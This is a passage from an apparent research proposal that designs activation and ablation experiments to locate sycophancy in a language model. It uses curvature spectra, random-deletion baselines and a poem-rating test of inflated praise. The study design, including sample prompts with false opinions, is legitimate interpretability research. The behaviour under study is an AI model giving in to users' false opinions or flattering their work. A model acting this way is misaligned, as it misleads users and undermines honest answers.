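| True opinion | "I believe the capital is Canberra." | Honest agreement |
| Irrelevant opinion | "I believe Sydney has the best beaches." | The effect of reading an opinion and a city's name |

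Most of the questions should be ones the model answers correctly without help. The rest should be ones it gets wrong, to test whether it can still learn from a user who is right. Half the questions would be for estimating the activation ratios and half for testing the ablations. With 500 test questions, the standard error of a rate near 50 per cent is about 2.2 percentage points.

The first measurement would compare how strongly different prompts activate the top and bottom of the curvature spectrum just before the answer. Prompts where the model agrees with a false opinion should differ from those where it agrees with a true one, because only the first kind involves sycophancy. They should also differ from prompts where the model rejects a false opinion. For this second comparison, the researchers would need to match questions by the model's confidence when the prompt contains no opinion.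 Otherwise, the difference might only show that the model agrees with false opinions more often on hard questions.

The second measurement would be an ablation. Let m be the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The pull of a false opinion is

m(no opinion) − m(false opinion)

and the pull of a true opinion is m(true opinion) − m(no opinion). Suppose m is 3 without an opinion and −1 with a false one, so the pull is 4. If an ablation changes these values to 2.5 and 1.5, the pull falls to 1. The model has lost three quarters of its sycophancy on that question and a little of its knowledge. If the pull of true opinions also falls by three quarters on questions the model cannot answer alone, the ablation has made it ignore users in general.

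The researchers should choose the layers before seeing any ablation results. They could test layers 23 to 25, which Merullo and colleagues edited, and layers 14 to 16, because Genadi and colleagues found the most useful attention heads near the middle of their models. In the gate and up projections of each set of layers, they would separately delete components from the bottom of the spectrum, components from the top, and components with high saliency (½hw²) on accepted false opinions relative to accepted true ones. They would continue each deletion until the loss on neutral chats rose by the same amount, such as 0.05 per token.

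For comparison, they would delete 100 random selections from the same matrices, each causing the same rise in loss, and another 100 matched on the squared size of the deleted weights. A deletion with no special effect would have about a 1 per cent chance of reducing the pull of false opinions more than all 100 selections in a given group. With three deletions in two sets of layers, the chance of at least one such result would be at most about 6 per cent.

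The competing accounts predict different results:

| Account | Activations | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy consists of narrow habits in low-curvature directions | Sycophantic agreement activates the bottom of the spectrum more than honest agreement does | Deleting the bottom reduces the pull of false opinions more than random deletions do, and true opinions keep their pull |
| Sycophancy is a by-product of general skills in high-curvature directions | Sycophantic and honest agreement both rely mainly on the top | Deleting the top reduces the pull of both true and false opinions, while deleting the bottom has little effect |
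| High Fisher information on a behaviour marks the weights it needs | No particular position on the general spectrum | Deleting high-saliency components reduces the pull of false opinions more than random deletions do |
| Curvature does not identify mechanisms | Activation ratios do not predict the effects of ablation | None of the three deletions consistently does better than random ones |

If the last account is right, components that the model needs on the same prompts should make a better target than components with similar curvature, as Mayner found when grouping the parts of smaller networks. Researchers could test this by deleting a group of components chosen by co-activation, again with the same rise in loss. They could also compress Noël's singular direction in the same model and calculate its curvature from G and A.

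Sycophantic praise would require a separate version of the test. The user could present the same short poem as their own work or as a stranger's, and the difference between the model's two ratings would measure how much the claim of authorship sways it. A poem that deserves a high rating would serve as the control for honest praise. If deleting the low-curvature end of the spectrum made the model less swayed by false opinions but left the inflated ratings unchanged, agreement and praise would have to be located separately on the spectrum.
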